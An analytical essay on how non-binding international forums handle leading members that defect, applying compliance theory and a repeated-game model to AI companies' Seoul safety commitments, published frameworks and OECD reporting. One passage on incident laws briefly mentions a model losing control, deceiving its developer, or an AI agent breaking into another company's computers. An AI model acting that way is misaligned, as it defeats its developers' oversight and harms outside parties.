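# Whether Non-Binding International Forums Can Keep a Leading AI Developer or State to Its Commitments

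## How non-binding forums work and why members might comply

A non-binding forum is an international body whose members make political promises without legal force, and it cannot penalize members that break them. The members meet, agree on a text, report on what they have done and discuss one another's reports. Governments use these forums for subjects including bank capital, exports of nuclear equipment and, since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence, on which a series of summits and several United Nations bodies have collected promises.

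Most forums need one or two members far more than the rest, because those members hold most of the capability that the commitments cover, such as the largest arsenals, the biggest banks or the most advanced AI systems. Such a state or company is a leading member. A forum can continue when a small member stops keeping its commitments, but it has no substitute for a leading member that defects, whether by breaking a commitment, openly refusing it or quietly dropping it while others still observe it. The other members often respond with conciliatory handling, which means private talks, help, delay or softer wording in place of a public finding or a penalty. This may keep the leading member in the forum and more or less compliant, but it may also convince everyone else that the promise is empty. Lawyers and political scientists have argued over which effect is stronger since the early 1990s,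 mostly with treaties in mind, and their arguments apply to non-binding forums with some adjustments.

### Promises, treaties and penalties

People who call a commitment "toothless" may mean, among other things, that it has no legal force or that it carries no penalties. A promise without legal force creates no obligation in international law, so a state that drops it breaks its word but not the law. A treaty without penalties does create an obligation, but its text prescribes no consequence for a breach. Such treaties are common. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) describes a review of fifty multilateral environmental agreements, of which thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration. Five more referred vaguely to "appropriate action", and ten named a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or enforcement in domestic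 law.

Downs explains why treaties whose penalties have never been used should not be treated as equivalent to treaties with no penalties. An effective threat does not have to be carried out, so a record of zero punishments is consistent with members either fearing the penalty or ignoring it. Similarly, when states settle disputes quietly between themselves, they may do so because they would otherwise face a formal procedure, like defendants who accept a plea bargain.

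Commitments also differ in ways other than legal force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Kenneth Abbott and four co-authors, 2000, included in Simmons and Steinberg's 2006 reader *International Law and International Relations*) ranks agreements by obligation, precision and delegation, meaning how far states hand interpretation and disputes to a third party. A non-binding forum ranks lowest on obligation, but its promises can still be precise, and it can still let outsiders check the facts.

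Individual members can punish a breach even though the forum itself cannot. They can withhold a loan or a technology transfer, shut the offender out of another venture, or stop complying themselves. Political economists count all of these as enforcement, whether or not the agreement mentions them. *What's left out and why?* examines when states write punishment into an agreement and when they leave it informal. It builds a statistical model of which agreements should contain enforcement provisions, then compares the agreements that lack them with the model's prediction.

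### Why states choose informal promises

States have few ways to make their promises believable, so Guzman finds it puzzling that they often choose soft law (commitments below the level of a treaty) or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, since each choice makes a promise even less believable. Lipson's classic answer, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), is that governments choose informality to avoid formal and visible pledges, escape the obstacles of ratification, reach agreement quickly and quietly, and stay free to change or renounce the terms later. The stakes of an informal agreement can be as high as any treaty's. Washington and Moscow settled the Cuban missile crisis through an exchange of letters and some secret oral promises. Formal negotiation is much slower. SALT II, the second strategic arms treaty between the two powers, took seven years to negotiate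 and then failed to win ratification in the Senate.

Vabulas (2014) adds that when governments are uncertain what others want or how the problem will develop, an informal body lets them look for common ground at low risk. It can also replace a formal organization when they want more ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Koremenos (2014) quotes the legal scholar Jacob Cogan, who argues that informal agreements shift authority to match differences in power "when those differences cannot be acknowledged formally". A forum may therefore need to be informal for its leading member to join, but this also makes it easier for that member to leave.

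Lipson argues that treaties and informal agreements rest on the same foundation, because no outside authority enforces either. A treaty makes a breach more politically damaging by publicly staking the government's reputation, which partners can treat as a bond that the government forfeits if it cheats. In the longer text that Simmons and Steinberg reprint, the strength of the bond depends on the immediate gain from cheating, how much the government values the future benefits it would lose, and how much the particular breach would damage its reputation. A breach may do little damage if nobody sees it, others have already cheated, or the wording was unclear enough to supply an excuse. Informal agreements usually put less reputation at stake because fewer people are watching and the officials who sign are less senior. But this is a difference of degree, and a promise that heads of government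 announce on camera may bind them more tightly than an obscure treaty.

Concern for reputation constrains governments least in an emergency. A government facing war or economic collapse cares less about its reputation in ten years, so it is most likely to break an agreement when its partners most need it to comply.

### Compliance and effect

A member can keep all its promises and still act exactly as it would have without them. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes compliance, whether conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, how far the rule brings about the change its makers wanted. Neither guarantees the other. When the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, pollution fell with output, and the successor states came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without doing anything to comply. Conversely,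 a demanding target may greatly change members' conduct even if most of them miss it.

Whaling is the standard example of states complying with a rule that changed little. Chayes and Chayes write in *On Compliance* (1993) that the parties to the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Raustiala explains that for most of the convention's history, the total quota roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. He also reports later evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch figures and may have exceeded its quotas substantially, so the record of full compliance rested partly on false reports.

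The Soviet figures show the importance of independent detection, meaning evidence of a breach that does not depend on the offender's own reports. A forum that relies on self-reporting is also open to partial disclosure, in which a member declares some of what it promised to reveal and omits or conceals the rest. This can be harder to handle than a refusal, because the member is visibly cooperating and the others can always tell themselves that the rest will follow.

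### The managerial account

The most influential argument for gentle treatment comes from Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both then at Harvard. They concede that nobody can measure whether states generally keep their agreements. Iraq, for example, consistently respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and they see no clear way to weigh one against the other. In their view, the claim that states usually comply and the claim that they break their word whenever it suits them are both starting assumptions, and the choice between them should depend on which is more useful for the inquiry at hand. For anyone who wants to improve compliance, they think it is more useful to assume that states generally tend to comply.

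Members might comply for several reasons. Governments don't have time to keep reassessing every commitment, and bureaucracies follow rules by default. States also negotiate agreements to suit their interests, and often revise their view of those interests during the negotiations. Finally, officials believe they ought to obey the law, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to make a strong case for it.

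Deliberate defiance is rare, they argue, and most apparent violations have one of three other causes. One is ambiguity. Drafters cannot foresee every application, and they sometimes cover a disagreement with wording that each side can interpret in its own way. World trade rules, for example, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Because the United States had not imposed a quota itself, it was arguable whether it had broken the rules.

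Another cause is lack of capacity. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, a government must change the conduct of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, technical judgment, competent officials and money. The last cause is time. Regulatory agreements are meant to bring about social and economic changes that take years, so members will still be short of the goal if they are checked partway through.

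The managerial account holds that most breaches come from unclear rules or lack of capacity, and that talk and assistance are the best remedies. Its supporters recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They also think a regime can do without strict compliance as long as its members find the overall level of compliance acceptable, given what the agreement is meant to protect.

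This argument needs two adjustments before it applies to a leading member of a non-binding forum. It rests partly on a sense of legal obligation, which a political promise creates faintly or not at all. Incapacity is also a less plausible excuse for a leading member. A superpower or a frontier AI company may well find a rule unclear, but it can rarely claim that it lacked the staff to file a report.

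### Depth of cooperation and the enforcement account

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept most of the facts in the managerial account, including that compliance is generally good and has owed little to enforcement, but they reject the lesson drawn from them. They compare scholars who find these facts reassuring to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier pieces.

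States seldom spend years negotiating agreements that they expect members to violate all the time, so the agreements that exist are disproportionately ones that members find easy to keep. Judging a compliance record therefore requires knowing how hard the commitments were to keep. Downs and colleagues assess this by the depth of cooperation, which is how far a commitment makes a member depart from what it would have done anyway. A company's promise to stop a profitable activity has a great deal of depth, while publishing a safety policy it has already written has almost none.

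Their model of a tariff agreement shows why depth calls for enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and may agree to equal cuts. As the cuts get larger, both countries gain, but the temptation to cheat while the other side keeps its tariffs low grows faster than the gain from mutual compliance. The only deterrent is a threat to abandon the agreement for some number of periods after a violation. For a 5 percent cut, a threatened punishment of two periods is enough. With an infinitely long punishment, the largest cut that the two can sustain is 37.19 percent, and anything deeper falls apart whatever they threaten. (These figures assume that each country values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now.)

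According to the enforcement account, members keep commitments that demand real sacrifice only if breaking them has consequences for them. On this account, agreements do not need penalties when everyone gains by following the same rule, as with procedures for emergencies at sea, because nobody has a reason to cheat.

Downs later looked for evidence in the fifty environmental agreements mentioned above, which came from a United Nations register and were all in force with the United States as a signatory. He and two colleagues scored each agreement on the strength of its enforcement provisions and on its depth, which they estimated by comparing conduct at the time of signature with published descriptions of the agreement's later impact. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, significant at the 0.01 level. By these estimates, the agreements that produced the largest changes also tended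 to have the strongest enforcement provisions.

The figure is suggestive, but Downs himself calls the depth measure crude. It uses the situation at signature as the baseline, so it counts every later change as an effect of the agreement, including changes with other causes, such as the Soviet collapse. It also measures the change members achieved rather than the change they promised. A strong correlation could therefore mean that penalties made deep agreements work, or that governments already intending to change were willing to accept penalties. Downs presents it chiefly as evidence of what states believe, and he allows that they could be wrong. He sees the same belief in the history of trade. Under the old GATT system, either party to a dispute could block the adoption of a ruling. Governments abolished that veto when they agreed on much deeper liberalization in the Uruguay Round.

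He also disputes the managerial account of why breaches happen. Negotiators may deliberately leave a term vague because they cannot agree on it, which gives a government that later wants to cheat an excuse. Capacity depends partly on will, since politicians tend to find more of it after a scandal. Assistance can also backfire. When a forum responds to a breach with money, the offender and members that have so far complied may both conclude that compliance is less urgent than they had thought. This spread of laxity from one unpunished breach to other members is imitation, the main harm that the enforcement account attributes to conciliatory handling.

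### What follows detection

Both accounts value transparency but expect different things from it. Chayes and Chayes, as quoted by Downs and colleagues, hold that a high probability of discovery deters a would-be violator "regardless of the prospect of sanctions" because it reduces the expected benefit of the violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had argued against that kind of confidence in *After Detection, What?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961). Arms control experts at the time were preoccupied with the technical means of detecting violations. Iklé argued that detection deters a government only if it also fears how the injured party will respond, and the injured party may do very little.

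Governments can have several reasons not to respond firmly when another country violates an arms agreement. The evidence may be open to dispute, or may come from sources that an intelligence service will not reveal. A firm response means spending money on arms that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary, and leaders who praised the agreement must admit that it failed. These reasons are stronger when the violator is a leading member, because its partners also need its help on other matters.

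Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, likewise treats detection as a precondition of enforcement but distinguishes the two, because those who can discover a breach often cannot act on it. Means of detection vary widely. Inspectors check the nuclear material of states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while most human rights bodies do little more than collect reports from governments. In many environmental regimes, private organizations expose violators.

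After a violation is detected and before members respond, a body may issue a finding of non-compliance, which is a formal statement that a named member has broken its obligations. Members usually have different information about what happened and how serious it was, so they disagree about what response it deserves. A finding carries no penalty of its own, but it gives them one version of events to act on, which may be why leading members work so hard to avoid being found non-compliant.

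### A repeated game with numbers

A small model with hypothetical numbers makes these arguments easier to compare. Two members play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, choosing in each round whether to comply. If both comply, each receives R = 3. If both defect, each receives P = 1. If only one defects, the defector receives T = 5 and the complying member receives S = 0. δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a member puts on the next round relative to the present one.

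Suppose that the other member detects a breach with probability q and answers a detected breach with probability s, and that an answer ends cooperation for good. By cheating once, a member gains T − R immediately. In exchange it runs a risk of q·s that it will receive P instead of R in every later round. Compliance pays when

δ · q · s · (R − P) ≥ (1 − δ) · (T − R).

Solving for δ gives the lowest weight on the future at which a self-interested member keeps its word.

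| Chance of detection (q) | Chance of an answer (s) | Payoff without cooperation (P) | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 |

If detection and a response are both certain, even a rather impatient member complies. If each has a 50 percent chance, the patience threshold rises to 0.8. Only the product of the two probabilities enters the formula, which is Iklé's argument in algebraic form. Certain detection with a one-in-four chance of a response therefore gives the same 0.8, and if a response never comes, no amount of detection or patience makes compliance worthwhile.

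The third row describes a leading member. It gets 2.5 a round without the agreement, so it loses only half a point per round when cooperation ends, while an ordinary member loses two. Its threshold is 0.8 even if the others catch and answer every breach. In practice they probably will not, because ending cooperation hurts them too, most of all when they lose a partner they need. The last row therefore combines a low s with a high P, and the leading member complies only if it values the next round at no less than 94 percent of the present one.

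Much depends on P, which is an assumption in the model. A leading member that faces a shared danger, such as an arms race or an accident in another country, may do much worse alone than it believes. Persuading it of this would lower P in its own calculation. This kind of influence fits the managerial account, since it works by argument and evidence, without threats.

### The case for leniency

The model also assumes the others never mistake compliance for a breach. Such mistakes are common in arms control and trade, and they change the advice considerably. Suppose honest conduct has a 5 percent chance of looking like cheating in each round. If the first apparent breach ends cooperation for good, cooperation has about a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty rounds, even if nobody cheats.

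Tit for tat, the strategy of copying whatever the other side did last, is less drastic but has a related problem. A false alarm provokes retaliation, which provokes more retaliation, and the two sides can go on punishing each other for an error. Downs does not favor unconditional leniency, but he accepts this point. He prefers to require more evidence before anyone punishes and to make the eventual punishment heavier. He notes that politicians find this hard to defend at home, because they appear to be ignoring violations while the evidence accumulates.

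Game theorists found another remedy in forgiving at random. Per Molander in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992, studied a strategy now called generous tit for tat, which always returns cooperation and lets some defections pass. How many it can afford to let pass depends on the payoffs. A single act of cheating gains T − R = 2, and an answer costs the cheat R − S = 3 in the next round, so the answer has to come at least two times in three. Constant cheating must not pay either, which at these payoffs would permit forgiveness up to half the time. The stricter limit governs, and the strategy forgives about one breach in three. (The calculation assumes players who care about the future almost as much as the present.)

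This result supports a conciliatory response when the evidence is uncertain, but not as a fixed policy. Generous tit for tat still retaliates against two breaches out of three, and a member that could count on forgiveness would cheat every time. If P rises to 2.5, constant cheating becomes more attractive, and the most forgiveness the others can offer without making cheating worthwhile falls from one breach in three to one in five. In this model, the others should therefore be less lenient with a leading member that does well alone than with an ordinary one, even though its importance tempts them to be more lenient.

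### What each account predicts

The two accounts imply different outcomes for disputes with powerful members. If the managerial account is right, breaches should cluster where the wording was vague or the member lacked means. Once the parties clarify the text or supply the means, the member should return to compliance fairly quickly without being threatened, and the others should carry on as before. Russia's difficulties under the ozone treaty after the Soviet collapse are a natural place to look for this pattern.

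If the enforcement account is right, a leading member will keep shallow promises and abandon deep ones when they become inconvenient. Talks to clarify an ambiguous rule will drag on because the ambiguity was deliberate. If the member does return to compliance, something should have changed its incentives shortly before, such as a blocked negotiation, a lost market or a rival's response. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is the obvious test, since Chayes and Chayes make it an exception to their claim that the Soviet arms control violations Washington alleged each year were debatable.

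Some cases will be hard to assign to either account. A forum may rewrite a rule to accommodate a powerful state, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it exempted India, which weakens the commitment without leaving a breach to record. Adherents of the managerial account can call this adaptation, while adherents of the enforcement account can call it surrender. The later conduct of the other members might distinguish the two, but that evidence is difficult to collect because a government that relaxes its own compliance seldom says whose example it followed.

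## What AI companies did with the promises made at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris (MLex, 2025). The commitments have no legal force, and the document contains no penalty for a breach and no procedure for judging one. The leading members of this agreement are companies, and the two host governments are the nearest thing to an authority.

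### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered commitments. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk is intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. The most demanding sentence is in the fourth commitment, where companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds. The other commitments cover investment in safety work, internal responsibility, public transparency, and the role of outsiders in assessing risks. To show how it was meeting the commitments, each company would publish a safety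 framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

Several qualifications soften these promises. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It can withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Its approach "may evolve in the future", a clause that became important in 2026, but the company must publish any change and its reasons.

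The commitments also vary a lot in how much they require companies to change. Companies that already had a framework needed to do almost nothing new to publish one. Anthropic, for example, had its Responsible Scaling Policy in place from September 2023. Not building a model would mean giving up a company's next product while competitors continued with theirs.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, took 10 February 2025 as the deadline and announced grades for the sixteen original signatories nine days later. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

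METR, a nonprofit that worked with Anthropic on the first such policy, counts more leniently, listing whatever frameworks exist. An early version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. This version already covers the companies that joined in February but shows Nvidia without a framework, so it probably dates from within a few weeks of the deadline. Ten of the eleven companies were original signatories. Between six and ten of the sixteen original signatories therefore kept the promise roughly on time, depending on how strictly one reads it.

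METR had counted twelve frameworks by March 2025, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve in December, including Nvidia's. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also finds that eight of the twenty signatories have not published a frontier safety policy, including all three Chinese signatories.

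The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check, covers nine companies, seven of them signatories. As of 3 June 2026, when its evidence ends, Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | EU Code of Practice | Report to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
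| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Declined | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Signed | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No public stance | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No public stance | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No public stance | No |

Z.ai's chief executive signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so indifference to the danger may not be the reason. Mistral disputes the institute's whole approach. It objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, whose customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. Axios also cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk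 and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This could affect the institute's grades, but much less its findings about whether a document exists.

Some published frameworks lack all or part of the central promise. In METR's December comparison, nine of the twelve contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's contains neither. A year and a half after Seoul, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories therefore had a public policy that covered both halves of the pledge not to develop or deploy. The Future of Life Institute lists four of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) as having weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

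### How well companies kept similar promises

A framework only describes what a company intends to do. The most careful measurement of what companies did covers an earlier set of promises, which seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws. It assesses each of the sixteen companies on what the company itself had published up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

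The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17 percent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned some points, and the other eleven companies scored zero. This commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points.

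A zero means that the researchers found no company document good enough to show that the company had kept the promise, though it may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly fits their business. The scores can also be too high, because a company's own account was enough to earn a point. The study measures how much companies showed the public, which was on average about half of what they had promised to do.

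It also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Perhaps the Frontier Model Forum's members scored well because they already had safety teams and published a lot. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a public report on what each company did, perhaps after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitments made a difference.

### Google's late model card

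Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full model card, which describes a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that a company spokesperson did not say whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google had promised the White House such reports, and had promised them again under the G7's code of conduct.

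On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of violating its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI, which published the letter, counts 63 parliamentarians on its page for the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). One of them, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treat the commitments as optional. Google had already called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

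Google has a reasonable defense based on the wording. Signatories promised to assess a model before deploying it, but not to publish the assessment by then. The promise of public transparency sets no deadline, so a three-week delay does not miss one. The clause on outsiders is weaker still, since companies only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. The provision on sharing more detail with governments also offered Britain little. It covers "trusted actors", including the signatory's home government, defined as the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters. Google signed, not DeepMind, so the home government is that of the United States.

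The delay undermined the purpose of the promise. Safety information is most useful to governments and customers when they are deciding whether to rely on a new model, and for three weeks they had to decide without it. Google had let the British institute examine earlier models, so it almost certainly understood what the British government hoped for. This weakens the managerial account, which holds that the rule was unclear and that adding a date would fix it.

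That government's response was conciliatory. Answering a July parliamentary question about ministers' assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She added that the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, was in discussions with all major developers about their frameworks. The government relied on this general statement and private talks, and neither Britain nor South Korea appears to have publicly found that Google broke its commitments. The accusation came from individual parliamentarians, who could embarrass the company but had no standing under the commitments to judge it.

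### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks. Its basic idea is that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if its protections were inadequate. Version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, dropped that promise. Several revisions followed, up to version 3.4.

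Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic justified the change by citing collective action problems. The general argument is that if one company pauses and the others continue, the dangerous capability still arrives, and the company that paused sacrifices a lot for very little added safety. That company is in the position of the complying member in the repeated game described earlier, who receives zero when the other side defects.

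METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried in particular about the loss of "binary thresholds". With a fixed threshold, a company has to make a decision when a model crosses it. If the company instead weighs the risks again each time, every step can look only slightly worse than the last, and it may never reach a point where stopping seems necessary. A simpler objection is that a pledge to pause matters only when the company would lose something by pausing. Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the pledge, so if their existence is reason enough to drop it, it is hard to say when the pledge would ever have bound the company.

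Anthropic can argue that it did not break the Seoul text, because one clause allows approaches to evolve if the company publishes its reasons. That clause covers the approaches in all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to develop or deploy. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must still stop if it fails to do so. The stricter reading is probably closer to what the host governments thought they were getting, but the wording supports Anthropic at least as well. The promise not to develop or deploy is also conditional, so Anthropic would clearly breach it only by going ahead with a model whose risks it had itself found intolerable. Still, dropping a commitment is defection in the sense used here, even when the company announces it and gives reasons. As with Gemini, neither host government appears to have called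 it a breach.

It is doubtful that other companies imitated Anthropic. Around the time of the Paris deadline, Google had already warned in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The index's reviewers complain of "moving goalposts" across the industry, and competition gives every leading developer the same motive to move them, whoever does so first.

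By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, this support is conditional on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The companies are in effect explaining their own behavior as the enforcement account does. They say they would slow down or pause if they could be sure that others were doing so too, and a promise without checks cannot give them that assurance.

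### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 countries took a less demanding approach and asked companies to describe what they do. The Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023 as G7 chair, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports. The questionnaire had 39 questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management, with no page limit or fixed format.

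The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten also included details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which the companies can later change or delete. Most did not separate current practices from plans. Few included numbers, so a reader could learn that a company tests its models for dangerous behavior but not how often the tests find any. Developers under intense public scrutiny, which had the most to report, sometimes gave less detail than others and pointed to their own published policies. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies may resist stricter comparison that would expose gaps in their practices.

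The OECD's reporting system is designed to allow partial disclosure. The OECD says it does not review, screen or verify reports before publishing them, and it tells companies to leave out confidential or sensitive information. A company that omits something embarrassing therefore breaks no rule, and other members have no basis for a complaint. The arrangement suits everyone involved and produces public documents that would not otherwise exist, but it provides no independent way to detect broken commitments.

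The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May 2026. It simplified reporting for small companies, adapted the questions to whether an organization develops or uses AI, and added newer subjects such as AI agents. The OECD's announcement mentions no outside audit or check on accuracy, although Bogen and colleagues had urged that reports at least indicate which parts an independent auditor had examined. More than fifty organizations pledged to report under the new version. The OECD's list shows 31 reports dated 2 October 2026, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. Amazon's latest report is from October 2025. Mistral, which pledged to report, is not on the list, and neither are Meta, xAI, Nvidia or the Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Chinese developers are based outside the G7, but companies from Israel, Romania and India, which are also outside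 it, have filed reports.

The revision has brought in many new participants but few of the leading AI companies that were missing. Meta has still never reported, although the participants include a South Korean preparatory school that has now reported twice.

### Who can demand an answer

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe what an organization does, a competent body can require it to justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The Seoul commitments partly meet the first condition and don't meet the other two. The rest has to come from national and European law, especially when an AI system causes harm or escapes its developer's control.

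California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving them. By comparison, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any external body. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats with one another. The forum says they have done so, but does not say which companies shared information or what they shared.

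The American definitions are narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside both laws, depending on whether it deceived its developer and how much damage it did.

A government can restrict a leading developer it has legal power over, even one that is important to an international forum. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its new model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. These were decisions by one government under its own law, and they concerned what the models could do, not whether the companies had kept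 a promise.

### Promise or law

More companies publish safety frameworks now than before Seoul, and the timing suggests that the promise contributed. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by March 2025 its total was twelve. That increase came before the European code appeared in July 2025 and before California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September. METR's total did not rise between March and December 2025, while those rules were taking shape. If law had been the main reason for publishing, the increase would probably have come later.

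The promise may not deserve all the credit. The European Union had already passed its AI Act, so large developers knew that duties were coming and may have started early. The companies that signed at Seoul were also those most inclined to publish. Eight signatories made the same promise with the same deadline but produced no framework that METR would count, apparently without consequence. The public deadline seems to have prompted companies that were already close to publishing and to have had little effect on the rest.

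Law has probably mattered more for what happened afterward. The Future of Life Institute observes that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and a violation can cost it up to a million dollars. That is little money for such a company, but it can no longer quietly ignore its framework. The European code is voluntary, though companies that decline it must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements. Mistral signed the code but still had no public framework in June 2026.

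Such laws can give a company a reason to publish less demanding commitments, because it must follow whatever it publishes. According to Zhang and colleagues, Senate Bill 53 requires a company to explain how it manages catastrophic risk and then to do what it has described, but does not require a pause. Anthropic dropped its pledge in the second month that the law was in force. Its stated reason was competition, and there is no evidence that the law motivated the decision.

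## How AI forums responded when the United States refused to take part

Most of the leading AI companies and most of the hardware are American. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations report that puts the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent, and China's at about 15 percent. This makes the United States the leading member of any forum on advanced AI. Between 2023 and 2026, it signed two summit declarations, declined a third, and signed a fourth that committed its signatories to very little.

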